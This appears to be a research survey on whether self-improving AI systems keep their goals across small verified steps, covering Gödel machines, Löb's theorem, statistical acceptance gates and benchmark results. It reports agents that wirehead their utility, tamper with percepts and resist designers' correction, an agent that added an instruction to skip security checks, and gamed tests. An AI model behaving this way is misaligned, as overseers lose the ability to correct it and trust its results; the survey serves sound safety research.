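# Can large gains in AI capability be reached by small checked steps, and do goals survive a change of architecture or world model?

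## What does it mean to improve a system in small checked steps?

An AI system improves itself when it makes lasting changes to itself that raise its performance. The system may be a single neural network, or a language model together with the instructions, stored notes and tools around it. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. It remained theoretical for decades, but small working examples now exist. Researchers have repeatedly worried that a system that rewrites itself may end up pursuing a different goal from the one it started with. An obvious precaution is to make small changes and check each one before keeping it. This works only if small changes can add up to large gains in capability, and only if it stays clear what counts as the same goal as the system around it changes.

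The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of self-improvement into four stages: the system diagnoses a weakness, proposes a change, evaluates it and, if it is accepted, builds it into the next version. Its example is a coding agent, a language model that writes and edits software, which repeatedly submits untested patches. In the first variant, the agent adds a standing instruction to run tests before submission and leaves its weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged. In the second, it changes the rule that selects past solutions for training, which affects how later versions learn. In the third, it rewrites the procedure that revises such rules. Only the third is recursive self-improvement in the survey's strict sense, because the system revises the mechanism that governs its future changes and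 then reuses it. In all three, the criteria for accepting a change come from outside the agent and stay fixed.

Programs that play the board game Go illustrate the other terms. A goal is the standard by which a system ranks outcomes when it chooses what to do; a Go program's goal is to win the game. An architecture is the fixed plan of a learning system (its parts, how they connect and what each computes), as distinct from the learned weights. AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, used one network to select moves and another to predict the winner, while its successor AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both (DeepMind, 2017). A representation is the way a system encodes what it has learned. A Go network might encode that a group of stones is in danger as one direction in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, and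 its ontology is the set of things, properties and states it uses to model the world. A Go program's ontology contains stones, points on a board and turns, but not the players or their surroundings.

A gate is the rule that accepts or rejects a proposed change. *AlphaZero*, a set of technical notes on the program of that name, reports that the program's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, replaced its network with a newly trained one only if the new network won at least 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always continued with the latest network. The 55% rule measured only playing strength, which was enough because the rules of Go define a win and no update to the network could change them. An agent with a broader task has no such fixed definition of success, so a gate that measures only its performance may accept a change that makes it better at the wrong thing.

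### The induction and its premises

The reason for caution predates these programs. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves and make their goals explicit. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) pointed out that a better algorithm or faster learning benefits a system for its entire future, but a change that subtly alters its goal lasts just as long and could be very bad by the system's present goal. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the general problem. An agent builds slightly better versions of itself, those build further versions, and the original agent needs some reason to trust that all its successors' goals will stay similar to its own.

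The small-step answer is a mathematical induction. The first version is A₀, and its successors are A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ. If A₀ has the right goal, and the gate accepts a successor only if it has the same goal as the version before it, then A₁ has the right goal, so A₂ does too, and so on up to Aₙ, however large n is. Nobody has to compare Aₙ with A₀ directly, which might be hopeless if Aₙ is far more capable. Each version is compared only with the one before it. The two differ by a small step, meaning a change that leaves most of the system as it was, so a checker can compare them part by part. The check may be a mathematical proof, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test.

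If A₀ has the wrong goal, even a perfect gate will preserve it. That aside, the argument is valid, but it assumes two premises that are open to doubt.

Improving a system in small checked steps assumes that a path of such steps leads to the better system, with every version along the way working and passing the check, or gate. Suppose the better system has one network where the present system has two. A version with the networks half merged may play worse than either system, and a gate that requires improvement at each step would then reject it. If the gate rejects every available step, the system keeps its goal only because it never changes. Some designs deliberately allow this. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a gate that tests an agent's proposed edits to itself and may refuse them indefinitely.

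The other premise is that "the same goal" keeps a fixed meaning along the path. This can fail even when nothing inside the system changes. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives the example of an AI whose goal is to maximise the metal that it bends into paper clips, and which makes an exact copy of itself. The copy's goal has the same wording, but "the metal that I bend" now refers to a different machine's output, and the two compete for the same metal. A checker that compared them bit by bit would find no difference. Salib, a legal scholar, expects such self-referring goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself.

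It is also unclear where a checker should look for the goal. The objective function, the formula that assigns reward during training, is easy to read and copy, but a system may learn to pursue something that was only correlated with reward. In one experiment that Salib recounts, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key, in a setting where chests outnumbered keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every available key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Salib argues that an AI that values bending metal could similarly train a successor on its own objective function and get one that values casting paper clips. The successor would make more paper clips but would still be a failure by the standard of the AI that built it. To rule this out, a checker would have to compare the learned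 goals, which are spread across billions of weights. Checking is harder still in an ontological crisis, where the successor models the world in new terms and its ontology lacks the things the old goal referred to.

### Large changes of design and large gains in capability

A system can become much more capable without a large change in its design. A design jump is a large change in architecture or ontology, whatever its effect on performance, and a capability jump is a large gain in what a system can do, whatever the size of the change that caused it. The two can occur together or separately.

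AlphaGo Zero is a fair example of both at once. It merged the two networks and took only the stones on the board as input, while earlier versions also used some hand-engineered features. It also did without rollouts, the fast random games that other Go programs play to judge a position. DeepMind said these differences helped improve its performance. But AlphaGo Zero also learned from games against itself, so the new architecture does not account for all of the improvement.

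Capability can jump without a jump in design. GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 at many tasks and worse at few or none, as Salib notes, yet the two OpenAI language models have nearly the same architecture and differ mainly in size and training data. The change was still not a small step, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 from scratch. Its weights don't correspond to GPT-2's, so no one could have compared what the two models had learned part by part. Running an unchanged program on much faster hardware comes closer to a large gain from a small change, but Salib doubts that even this is safe for the program's goal. He compares it to running a simulated human brain at very high speed. The simulated brain would face different opportunity costs from the original person and find it hard to deal with objects in a slow world, so its priorities might shift.

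Engineers can easily make a design jump without a capability jump by replacing a network with one of a different architecture and stopping training when the new network matches the old one's test scores. A gate based only on scores would register no change, even though the internal structure that a closer check relied on is gone. Finally, the coding agent's new instruction to run its tests is neither kind of jump, and neither is a routine round of training in AlphaGo Zero.

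The induction depends on whether a checker can still compare each version with the next, which is hard to judge from the size of the gain.

### How small risks add up

No practical gate is perfect. Suppose each step carries an independent 1% chance of a goal change that the gate fails to detect. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one undetected change is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a single redesign could reach the same capability with a 30% chance of changing the goal, it would be thirty times as risky as any one step but less than half as risky as the whole path. Under these assumptions, any path of 36 or more steps is riskier than the redesign.

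For 100 steps to be safer than the redesign, which has a 30% risk, the risk per step, p, must satisfy (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ > 0.7, which puts p below about 0.36%. Each step must therefore be roughly 84 times less risky than the redesign just to match its total risk. With 1,000 steps, the threshold falls to about 0.036%. These percentages are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that a series of small steps is not safer than one large change just because each step is small.

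The risk of a step is the share of proposals that are unsafe multiplied by the gate's false-acceptance rate, which *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) defines as the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change. If one proposal in ten would alter the goal and the gate misses one in ten of those, the risk is 1%. Small steps help when less can go wrong in each one or when a checker can inspect them more closely. But over an unlimited number of steps, any constant risk eventually leads to failure. Scrivens therefore requires the false-acceptance rates to have a finite sum, which leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. For example, if the rate is 1% at the first step, 1/4 of 1% at the second, 1/9 of 1% at the third and so on, the total never exceeds about 1.6%. Scrivens also requires the rates at which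 the gate accepts safe changes to have an infinite sum, because otherwise improvement eventually stops. This second requirement rules out a gate that avoids risk by rejecting every change.

The 63% figure also assumes that failures at different steps are independent. With a 1% risk at each of 100 steps, the expected number of undetected goal changes is one whether or not the steps are independent, but dependence changes how the failures cluster. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the gate has a blind spot that makes it miss a goal change at every step. Then the chance of any failure on the path is only 1%, but such a failure affects all 100 steps. At the other extreme, if exactly one failure is certain to occur somewhere on the path, the chance is 100%. When the same checker runs the same tests at every step, some clustering seems likely, which would lower the chance of any failure below 63%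 but make failure more extensive when it occurred.

The risk also may not stay constant. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that can alter what it can represent, how it learns or which edits it accepts may keep up its short-term performance while becoming harder to correct later. One bad step then makes later steps more dangerous. The process that proposes edits may also exploit any statistical slack in the gate, a problem that *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* aims to contain. The more candidates the process tries, the more likely it is to find one that the gate accepts by mistake.

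Later steps might instead repair earlier errors. If each step has a 1% chance of corrupting a sound goal and a 10% chance of restoring a corrupted one, the chance that the current version has the wrong goal after 100 steps is only about 9%, even though the chance of at least one corruption along the way is still 63%. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, an essay from the same circle of online forums as the entry on tiling, argues that a capable agent that starts close enough to human values will converge on them, because it can work out, or be persuaded, that it ought to learn them better. That may hold for a goal that refers to something outside the agent, which later versions can consult again. The argument is much weaker where the goal exists only in the agent because, by Omohundro's reasoning, a version with an altered goal judges further changes by that goal and has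 reason to protect it.

Pu and colleagues describe a relevant experiment, though it concerns a security rule rather than a goal. Roesner and Kohno tampered with the benchmark used by Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own improvement procedure. The rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

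Counting failures also ignores their size. A goal that shifts by one unit in a random direction at each of 100 steps ends up about ten units from where it began, but it ends up 100 units away if every shift is in the same direction. Selection for high scores can keep pushing the goal in one direction. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that comes to favour publishable findings over independent replication. This is goal drift, a change in what a system pursues that builds up over successive modifications. Each shift may be small enough to pass a check against the previous version. Detecting the total change requires a comparison with a much earlier version, perhaps A₀ itself, which the induction was supposed to make unnecessary.

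## How can a system check a change to itself by proof?

A gate that relies on tests can miss a bad change, and the misses add up over many steps. If a gate instead requires a mathematical proof, it never accepts a bad change as long as the proof's premises are true and the proof checker works, so a thousand accepted changes carry no more risk than one. The remaining risk is that the premises, which every step shares, are false.

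### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a design for a system that checks changes to itself by proof. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. The machine runs a program, p, with two parts. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for better versions of p, including better versions of the proof searcher itself.

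The search starts from axioms stored in p. They describe how the hardware works, what each operation costs, what the designers know about the environment and what p itself initially contains. They also include the rules of probability and a utility function, a formula that turns the state of the machine and its environment into a number to maximise. In Schmidhuber's main example, this number is the total reward that the machine can expect between now and the end of its life:

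u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each time step and T is the last step.

The searcher writes a candidate program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, and tries to prove a target theorem about it. The theorem compares two futures that divide at some time t₁. In one, the machine hands control to switchprog, which may rewrite all of p. In the other, p keeps running and the searcher keeps looking for alternatives. The target theorem is:

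u(switch at t₁) > u(no switch at t₁)

The searcher generates proofs by running many proof-writing programs, giving more time to those with a higher prior probability, usually the shorter ones. These programs can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording what the machine's memory contains, so they cannot write an invalid line. If one of them proves the target theorem while there is still time before t₁, the machine makes the switch. Otherwise the search continues.

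The second future, in which the search continues, includes everything the searcher might find later, so the machine does not always take the first improvement it finds. Suppose the present problem solver would earn 100 units of reward over the rest of the machine's life, and a candidate would earn 103 but would delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would otherwise soon find a program that earns 120, continuing to search is worth almost 120. The target theorem for the first candidate is then false, so the machine does not switch to it.

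Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this. It assumes that a formula can express the utility function and that the axioms do not lead to a contradiction. If so, whenever the machine switches to a new program, switching has higher utility than waiting for any alternative that the searcher would produce later. The proof is short because the target theorem already compares the switch with all those alternatives.

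The machine can also accept a temporary loss. Schmidhuber imagines one with a known life of 100 years that spends ten of them building faster hardware, because it has proved that it will gain more in the remaining ninety than it loses in those ten. A rule that required better performance after every step would have blocked the project in its first year. A half-finished redesign may work worse than either the old system or the new one, but a Gödel machine could still accept it if it had a proof that covered the whole plan.

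The theorem guarantees less than the word "optimal" suggests. Consistent axioms can be false, for example if they describe a faulty chip as a sound one, and a valid proof from false axioms may lead the machine to make a harmful switch. The theorem also compares a switch only with what this particular searcher would find. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any improvement, because the machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of an improvement exists, humans cannot do much either, but engineers regularly improve neural networks without proving anything about them, by trying a change, measuring the result and accepting some chance of being wrong.

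The machine may rewrite its utility function, like any other part of p, but only after it proves that the rewrite is better according to the present function. Schmidhuber considers a bogus replacement that would assign huge rewards in the near future. The machine would reject it, because rewards that exist only under the new function don't count under the present one.

### Proof sets no limit on the size of a change

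The target theorem contains no term for how much of p the new program replaces, so any change, from a one-line edit to a total rewrite, passes if and only if the searcher finds a proof. Schmidhuber describes a case in which the machine should delete even its own proof searcher, because the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible forever, and time spent on proofs is wasted.

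So a system that checks itself by proof needs small steps only because their proofs may be easier to find. Schmidhuber thinks they often will be, and he expects the machine to speed up parts of its proof searcher more often than it replaces the whole. To prove that a subroutine that runs twice as fast is worth having, for instance, the machine would only have to show that utility is higher with it than without it, without calculating either value.

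The length of an edit doesn't reliably show how hard it will be to prove correct. An engineer can replace an entire sorting routine with one that works on a different principle, and the proof can be short because both routines return the same sorted list. Changing a single number in the rule that decides when to stop searching is a tiny edit, but its effects on the machine's later behavior may be impossible to work out. A proof is easy when most of the old argument for the program's correctness still applies after the change. In neural networks, nobody has a specification of what each group of weights is supposed to do, so no statement like "this part returns a sorted list" carries over from one version to the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine, like the Statistical Gödel Machine, relies on tests rather than proofs.

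### Trusting a successor that uses the same proofs

Another difficulty arises when the new version will also act on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents whose successive versions are so alike that they repeat like tiles on a floor. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle to the most direct way of defining such agents.

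Let T be a consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic, and let "T proves P" mean that the statement P can be proved from T's axioms. Anyone who trusts T accepts that if T proves P, then P is true. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove this conditional only when it already proves P, and then the conditional isn't needed to establish P.

Let L be the self-referential statement "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and from these two it proves P. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". Now assume that T also proves "if T proves P, then P". The two conditionals together imply "if T proves L, then P", which is L itself. So T proves L, and therefore P.

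Suppose an agent, A₀, takes an action only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. It considers building A₁, which follows the same rule with the same T but thinks faster. A₀ can prove that A₁ will take an action only after proving it safe. To conclude that A₁'s actions will be safe, A₀ must also prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action that A₁ might take. By Löb's theorem, A₀ can prove this conditional only for actions that it can already prove safe. It could check A₁'s actions one at a time, but then it would gain little from a faster successor.

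This is the Löbian obstacle. It arises even when A₁ is an exact copy of A₀, so taking smaller steps does not remove it. It also appears to affect the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber answers the worry that later rewrites could be destructive by pointing out that the machine makes the first rewrite only after proving it useful for all the later ones it affects. That is a good answer about safety, because the machine never switches without a proof. But the value of a faster proof searcher depends on the later switches it leads to, which will rest on proofs from the same axioms. If the machine cannot prove that such switches are good in general, it may reject even the doubling of speed that Schmidhuber expected to be easy to justify, and so keep its goal but hardly improve.

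If a designer added an axiom to T saying that everything the enlarged system proves is true, then by Löb's theorem the enlarged system would prove every statement, including that every action is safe.

A partial remedy is a ladder of formal systems. The first, T₀, is ordinary arithmetic. T₁ adds axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. Each system after T₀ can prove that whatever the one below it proves is true, but none can prove this about itself. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈.

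Each successor reasons in a weaker system than the agent that built it, even though the purpose was to build better agents. After 100 handovers, the latest version reasons in T₀, the last system in the sequence. Each handover uses up one system, whether the new version differs by one line or by everything. An agent with a limited number of handovers would do better to save them for large redesigns, which is the opposite of the small-step strategy.

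Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but regarded them as only partial answers. Another response is to give up certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches some first results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility under versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. Such an agent can trust a successor to a high degree without a proof that every action the successor takes will be safe. But small risks can then add up again, and requiring proof was meant to prevent that.

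### Reasoning about a smarter successor

Even an agent that could trust its own proofs would have trouble predicting a smarter successor. In *Vingean Reflection*, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician who wrote about how hard it is to imagine characters smarter than their author.

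An amateur Go player cannot predict every move AlphaGo Zero will make, because an amateur who could would play just as well. The amateur can still be confident that AlphaGo Zero will win. Similarly, an agent cannot work out each of a smarter successor's choices in advance, so it has to reason abstractly, for example by proving that the successor will act only when it has good grounds to think the action serves the goal. Fallenstein and Soares doubt that real agents will rely entirely on formal proofs, but they study proofs because they consider them the best available model of this abstract reasoning.

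A system needs to reason abstractly about a changed version of itself when the new version is more capable, not merely because its design is different. If the same program runs on hardware a thousand times faster, its choices can become unpredictable to the slower original, which has no time to work through them. Any proof about how the program selects its actions still holds, provided that the proof doesn't depend on speed. If a different program of equal ability replaces the original, the original may be able to predict many of the new program's choices, but it needs a new proof about how the new program makes them.

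A design jump therefore does make Vingean reflection harder, but how much harder depends on what it replaces. Suppose an agent has a planner that proposes plans and a separate checker that allows only those with a proof of safety. Engineers could replace the planner with something completely unfamiliar, and the old argument about the checker would still apply. The new planner would be limited to actions the old checker could verify, and the Löbian obstacle would remain, but neither problem depends on how unfamiliar the planner is. If the redesign also replaces the checker, or spreads its work across the whole system, the agent needs a new safety argument from scratch. A small step leaves most of the system unchanged, so most of the old argument still applies. Today's neural networks have no separate checker like this, so redesigning a network is likely to be the harder case.

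### Which agents keep their utility function?

So far the agent has wanted to keep its goal, as Omohundro argued goal-seeking systems generally will. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modeled his argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent takes an action at each time step and receives a percept, meaning an observation. Its history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a utility function, u, gives each history a value between 0 and 1. With each action, the agent also chooses the utility function to use at the next step. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's power to change itself by letting it choose any function at any time without penalty. They then compare three kinds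 of agent.

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Its best plan is to adopt a function that gives every history a value of 1. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest possible score, whatever happens in the world. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that permanently sets its utility to 1, so it no longer has a reason to play well. In the worst case, the agent would care only about surviving to keep its high score.

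An ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, but it predicts its own later actions as if changing itself would not affect them. It is therefore indifferent between keeping its goal and replacing it, and may damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts that a modified version of itself will act differently. In the chess example, it predicts that a version with a utility of 1 for every game would win fewer games, which its current function rates as worse. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version will choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. The proof works by induction from each version to the next, because each version evaluates a change by its own utility function before making it. Bill Hibbard had earlier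 proved only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The result from Everitt and colleagues covers every optimal policy, so it holds however the agent breaks ties.

The result assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do, which is hard to know for a large neural network. It covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so a later version might behave badly in circumstances that its predecessors expected never to arise. The agent may also tamper with what it perceives, for instance by altering the chess program to report a win. If the designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the function, because a correction would score worse under the function it already has.

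The model also assumes that the utility function's domain, the set of things to which it assigns values, never changes. Actions and percepts come from fixed lists, and every utility function the agent can choose is defined over histories made from those lists, so the original function can evaluate anything a later version does. The Gödel machine relies on a similar condition, since its utility function takes the states of the machine and its environment as input, and the axioms fix what those states are. In Everitt and colleagues' model, even a new sensor could violate the condition, because its readings would not be on the list of percepts and the original function would give them no value. An ontological crisis would violate it more thoroughly, because the agent would no longer describe the world in the terms that define its goal.

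### A claimed equivalence with the Gödel machine

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a July 2026 preprint, that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own operation and act on what it learns. They also claim that their design for such a system is equivalent to the Gödel machine, which would give it the same guarantee of global optimality.

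The design relies on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that makes it possible to write a program with access to its own complete source code. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, passes a record of the simulation to an evaluator, and then uses a modifier to write its successor. Nearly any evaluator and modifier will work, as long as they always finish and produce an answer.

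The claimed equivalence holds only after Zhang and colleagues modify their general design. They replace the evaluator with one that accepts a change only when it finds a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, replace the modifier with a proof searcher like his, and supply the axioms and the utility function. The two systems then accept a change under the same condition by definition, so the equivalence is close to a restatement of what they put in. Optimality carries over only under Schmidhuber's assumptions. Zhang and colleagues say their general design avoids the limits set by Löb's theorem because it works with a limited model of itself and does not try to prove itself correct. That argument no longer applies once proof becomes the test for a change.

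Another of their theorems shows that a program of their kind can reach any other program through a finite series of changes, and that every version before the last can still read and modify itself. In the proof, however, the evaluator accepts everything. The program stores one string of symbols after another in a part of itself that has no fixed role, until a string matches the text of the target program. It then replaces itself with the target in a single step. The theorem therefore doesn't supply the path that small-step improvement needs, because the earlier steps prepare for the redesign without dividing it into parts that a gate could check separately.

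Zhang and colleagues also prove that no gate can correctly decide for every possible program whether it meets a given standard of performance. Schmidhuber had dismissed a similar objection because such results concern infinitely many possible cases, while a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. He is right that the result does not rule out proofs about particular programs, but that does not make those proofs any easier to find. Zhang and colleagues also find that a program with complete power over its own code can rewrite any safety rule in that code, along with the evaluator that enforces it, which is more troubling for goal preservation. A rule that must hold unconditionally therefore has to be kept outside the program, where the program cannot write.

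Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing language models show only "quasi-introspection", a partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. They find no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, which are far too numerous to fit in the text that a model can process at once. An agent built around a language model can rewrite the ordinary code that surrounds the model, and Kleene's theorem applies directly to that code. But this rewriting does not change the model itself, which provides most of the agent's capability.

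## How can a system check changes by testing, and do passed tests add up?

Nobody can prove much in advance about what a large neural network will do, so today's self-improving systems rely on tests. The simplest gate runs the current and proposed versions on validation problems, which developers set aside for comparing versions, and keeps whichever scores higher. This kind of gate is called greedy because it accepts any measured gain, however small.

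### How a measured gain can hide a loss

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a greedy gate that accepted a harmful change. A language model was solving problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, under written instructions that the system could revise. The instructions told the model to stop at the first program in a readable form. In the 17th round, the system proposed telling the model to stop once its program would pass the exercise's first example. The gate compared the two versions of the instructions on 40 problems. The new version did better on four, worse on two and the same on 34, and the average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the gate accepted it. On 300 test problems that the gate never used, the score fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

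One of the test problems asks for the smallest and largest number of days off in a Martian year of n days, if every week has five working days followed by two days off. In the first example, n is 14, which is exactly two weeks, and both answers are 4. The new version's program ignored the days left over after the last full week when it calculated the maximum. It got the first example right but failed the second, where n is 2, and passed only one of the five test cases. The old version's program passed all five.

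The gate's decision depended on just six problems. If the change made no difference and each problem was equally likely to favor either version, the new version would still win at least four of the six about 34% of the time.

Using more problems would reduce this noise, but reusing problems creates a bias that is harder to remove. In these experiments, the gate drew 40 problems from a pool of 200 in each of 30 rounds, so a typical problem could come up about six times. The part of the system that proposes changes also reads about earlier failures, so it may find changes that help only with the problems in the pool.

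### A budget for errors over the whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine asks for stronger evidence. It freezes a proposed version, compares it with the current one on newly drawn problems, and accepts it only if the results would be very unlikely from a version that was no better. Before the k-th comparison it sets an error level, αₖ, which is the highest chance it will take of accepting such a version. Wu and colleagues require these levels to add up to no more than a total budget, δ. One rule that works is:

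αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With a budget of 5%, the levels are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 5% however long the run. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors depend on one another, so the chance that the machine ever accepts a version that is no better is at most 5%. If it makes no such error, each accepted version has a higher true score than the one before. Passed tests add up in this sense as long as the score and the source of the problems stay the same.

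Wu and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier. They trained three copies of the current network with different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and selected the most promising copy. On 25,000 random draws from a pool of images reserved for the test, the copy was right and its parent wrong 3,941 times, while the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate accepted the copy. They then trained three more copies from the accepted network. The best of these had looked 0.43 percentage points better during development, but in the new comparison it won 401 times and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. As with a proof, neither decision depended on the size of the change.

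It is less clear that the overall error budget is worth the extra testing. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues let a program for approximating integrals adjust how finely it divided each calculation. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, a gate that used only eight test problems accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. The Statistical Gödel Machine never did, and its final version solved 77.7% of the integrals, compared with 75.8% for the eight-problem gate, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that tested each change at the 5% level, with no error budget for the whole run, also made no errors, and it performed very slightly better than the Statistical Gödel Machine with fewer comparisons.

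In a second set of simulations, the overall budget did reduce errors, from 3–4% of runs to about 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were cases of accepting a change that made no difference, and the system also accepted fewer useful changes. A limit of 5% per test is a worst case, and over only 40 rounds the actual error rate may stay far below it.

### Small improvements are expensive to confirm

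Wu and colleagues give a formula for the number of problems that is enough for one simple test. If the true improvement is μ, the error level is α and β is an acceptable chance of missing the improvement, the test needs slightly more than:

n = (2/μ²) × [√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β)]²

Small steps may be easier to inspect part by part, but they are harder to confirm by test scores. At a 5% significance level and with a 20% chance of missing the improvement, a test needs about 1,800 problems to detect a gain of ten percentage points and about 180,000 to detect a gain of one point. A system that makes the ten-point gain in ten equal steps and checks each one therefore needs about 1.8 million problems, a thousand times as many as for a single large step. A more efficient test would need fewer, especially if the two versions agree on most problems, but the total would still rise as the steps became smaller.

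An error budget adds to the difficulty because the significance level becomes stricter as the run continues. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, with at most 512 observations per test, their gate had a 28.7% chance of accepting a given improvement at the 5% level. At the stricter level for the tenth attempt, the chance was 4.6%, and no test could have raised it above 14.6%. They also prove that if the evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite even over an endless run. Such a gate eventually stops the improvement that Scrivens's second requirement was meant to sustain.

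### TRUST: a bet against the new version

Gao, Qi and Cui designed a less strict gate, TRUST, for systems that revise their own harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model with fixed weights. TRUST counts an accepted change as an error only if the new version is worse than the current one by at least a set tolerance, which was ten percentage points in the main experiments. It also limits the expected proportion of errors among accepted changes (the "false evolution rate") rather than the chance of any error in the run. They set this limit at 30%.

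For each proposal, the null hypothesis, the claim that the evidence has to overturn, is that the new version is worse by ten points or more. TRUST measures the evidence against this claim as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on the new version, one problem at a time. Let D be the new version's score on a problem minus the current version's, so that D lies between −1 and 1, and let Y = (1 + D)/2. If the null hypothesis is true, the average of Y is at most 0.45. After each problem, the gambler's capital is multiplied by:

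1 + η × (Y − 0.45)/0.45

Here η is the fraction of the capital that the gambler stakes. If the gambler stakes half, a clear win for the new version multiplies the capital by 1.61, a tie multiplies it by 1.06, and a clear loss halves it. A tie increases the capital because it is a better result than the null hypothesis predicts.

If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, and so has at most a 1% chance of ever turning a capital of 1 into 100. Any greater chance would make the expected capital larger than 1. TRUST can therefore check the capital after every problem, accept a proposal as soon as the capital reaches 100, and be wrong at most 1% of the time. If the capital hasn't reached 100 after 40 problems, TRUST keeps the current version. On the harmful APPS change, which had two losses, a gambler who always staked half the capital would have ended with about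 9.

The threshold depends on the error budget. If TRUST spreads its 30% equally over 30 rounds, each round gets 1%, and the first accepted change needs a capital of 100. After three accepted changes, the error level for the fourth rises to 4% and the threshold falls to 25, because a mistaken fourth change would be only one of four accepted changes. A language model also examines each proposal and can raise or lower its share of the budget. A poor judgment may waste some of the budget but cannot break the guarantee.

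TRUST also has to correct for reused problems. When it may draw a problem that has appeared before, it raises the figure of 0.45 by up to 0.01, which amounts to assuming that reuse inflates the new version's advantage by at most two points. The guarantee depends on that assumption, and Gao and colleagues offer no way to estimate the right correction from data. In one of their settings, 23% of the accepted changes failed to improve the test score when no correction was used. With a correction three times the usual size, every accepted change improved it, but the system's total gain fell from 11.6 points to 7.1.

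### What happened on three benchmarks

Gao and colleagues tested five gates on APPS and two sets of reading questions, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA requires a system to combine facts from several passages, and DROP requires steps such as counting or arithmetic. They ran each gate five times on each benchmark with each of two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Every run had 30 rounds, and the system could edit its reasoning rules, choice of source passages, memory and workflow. The last two gates in the table are versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, and PACE limits the chance of error in each round separately.

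| Gate | Mean final gain (points) | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Improving proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% |

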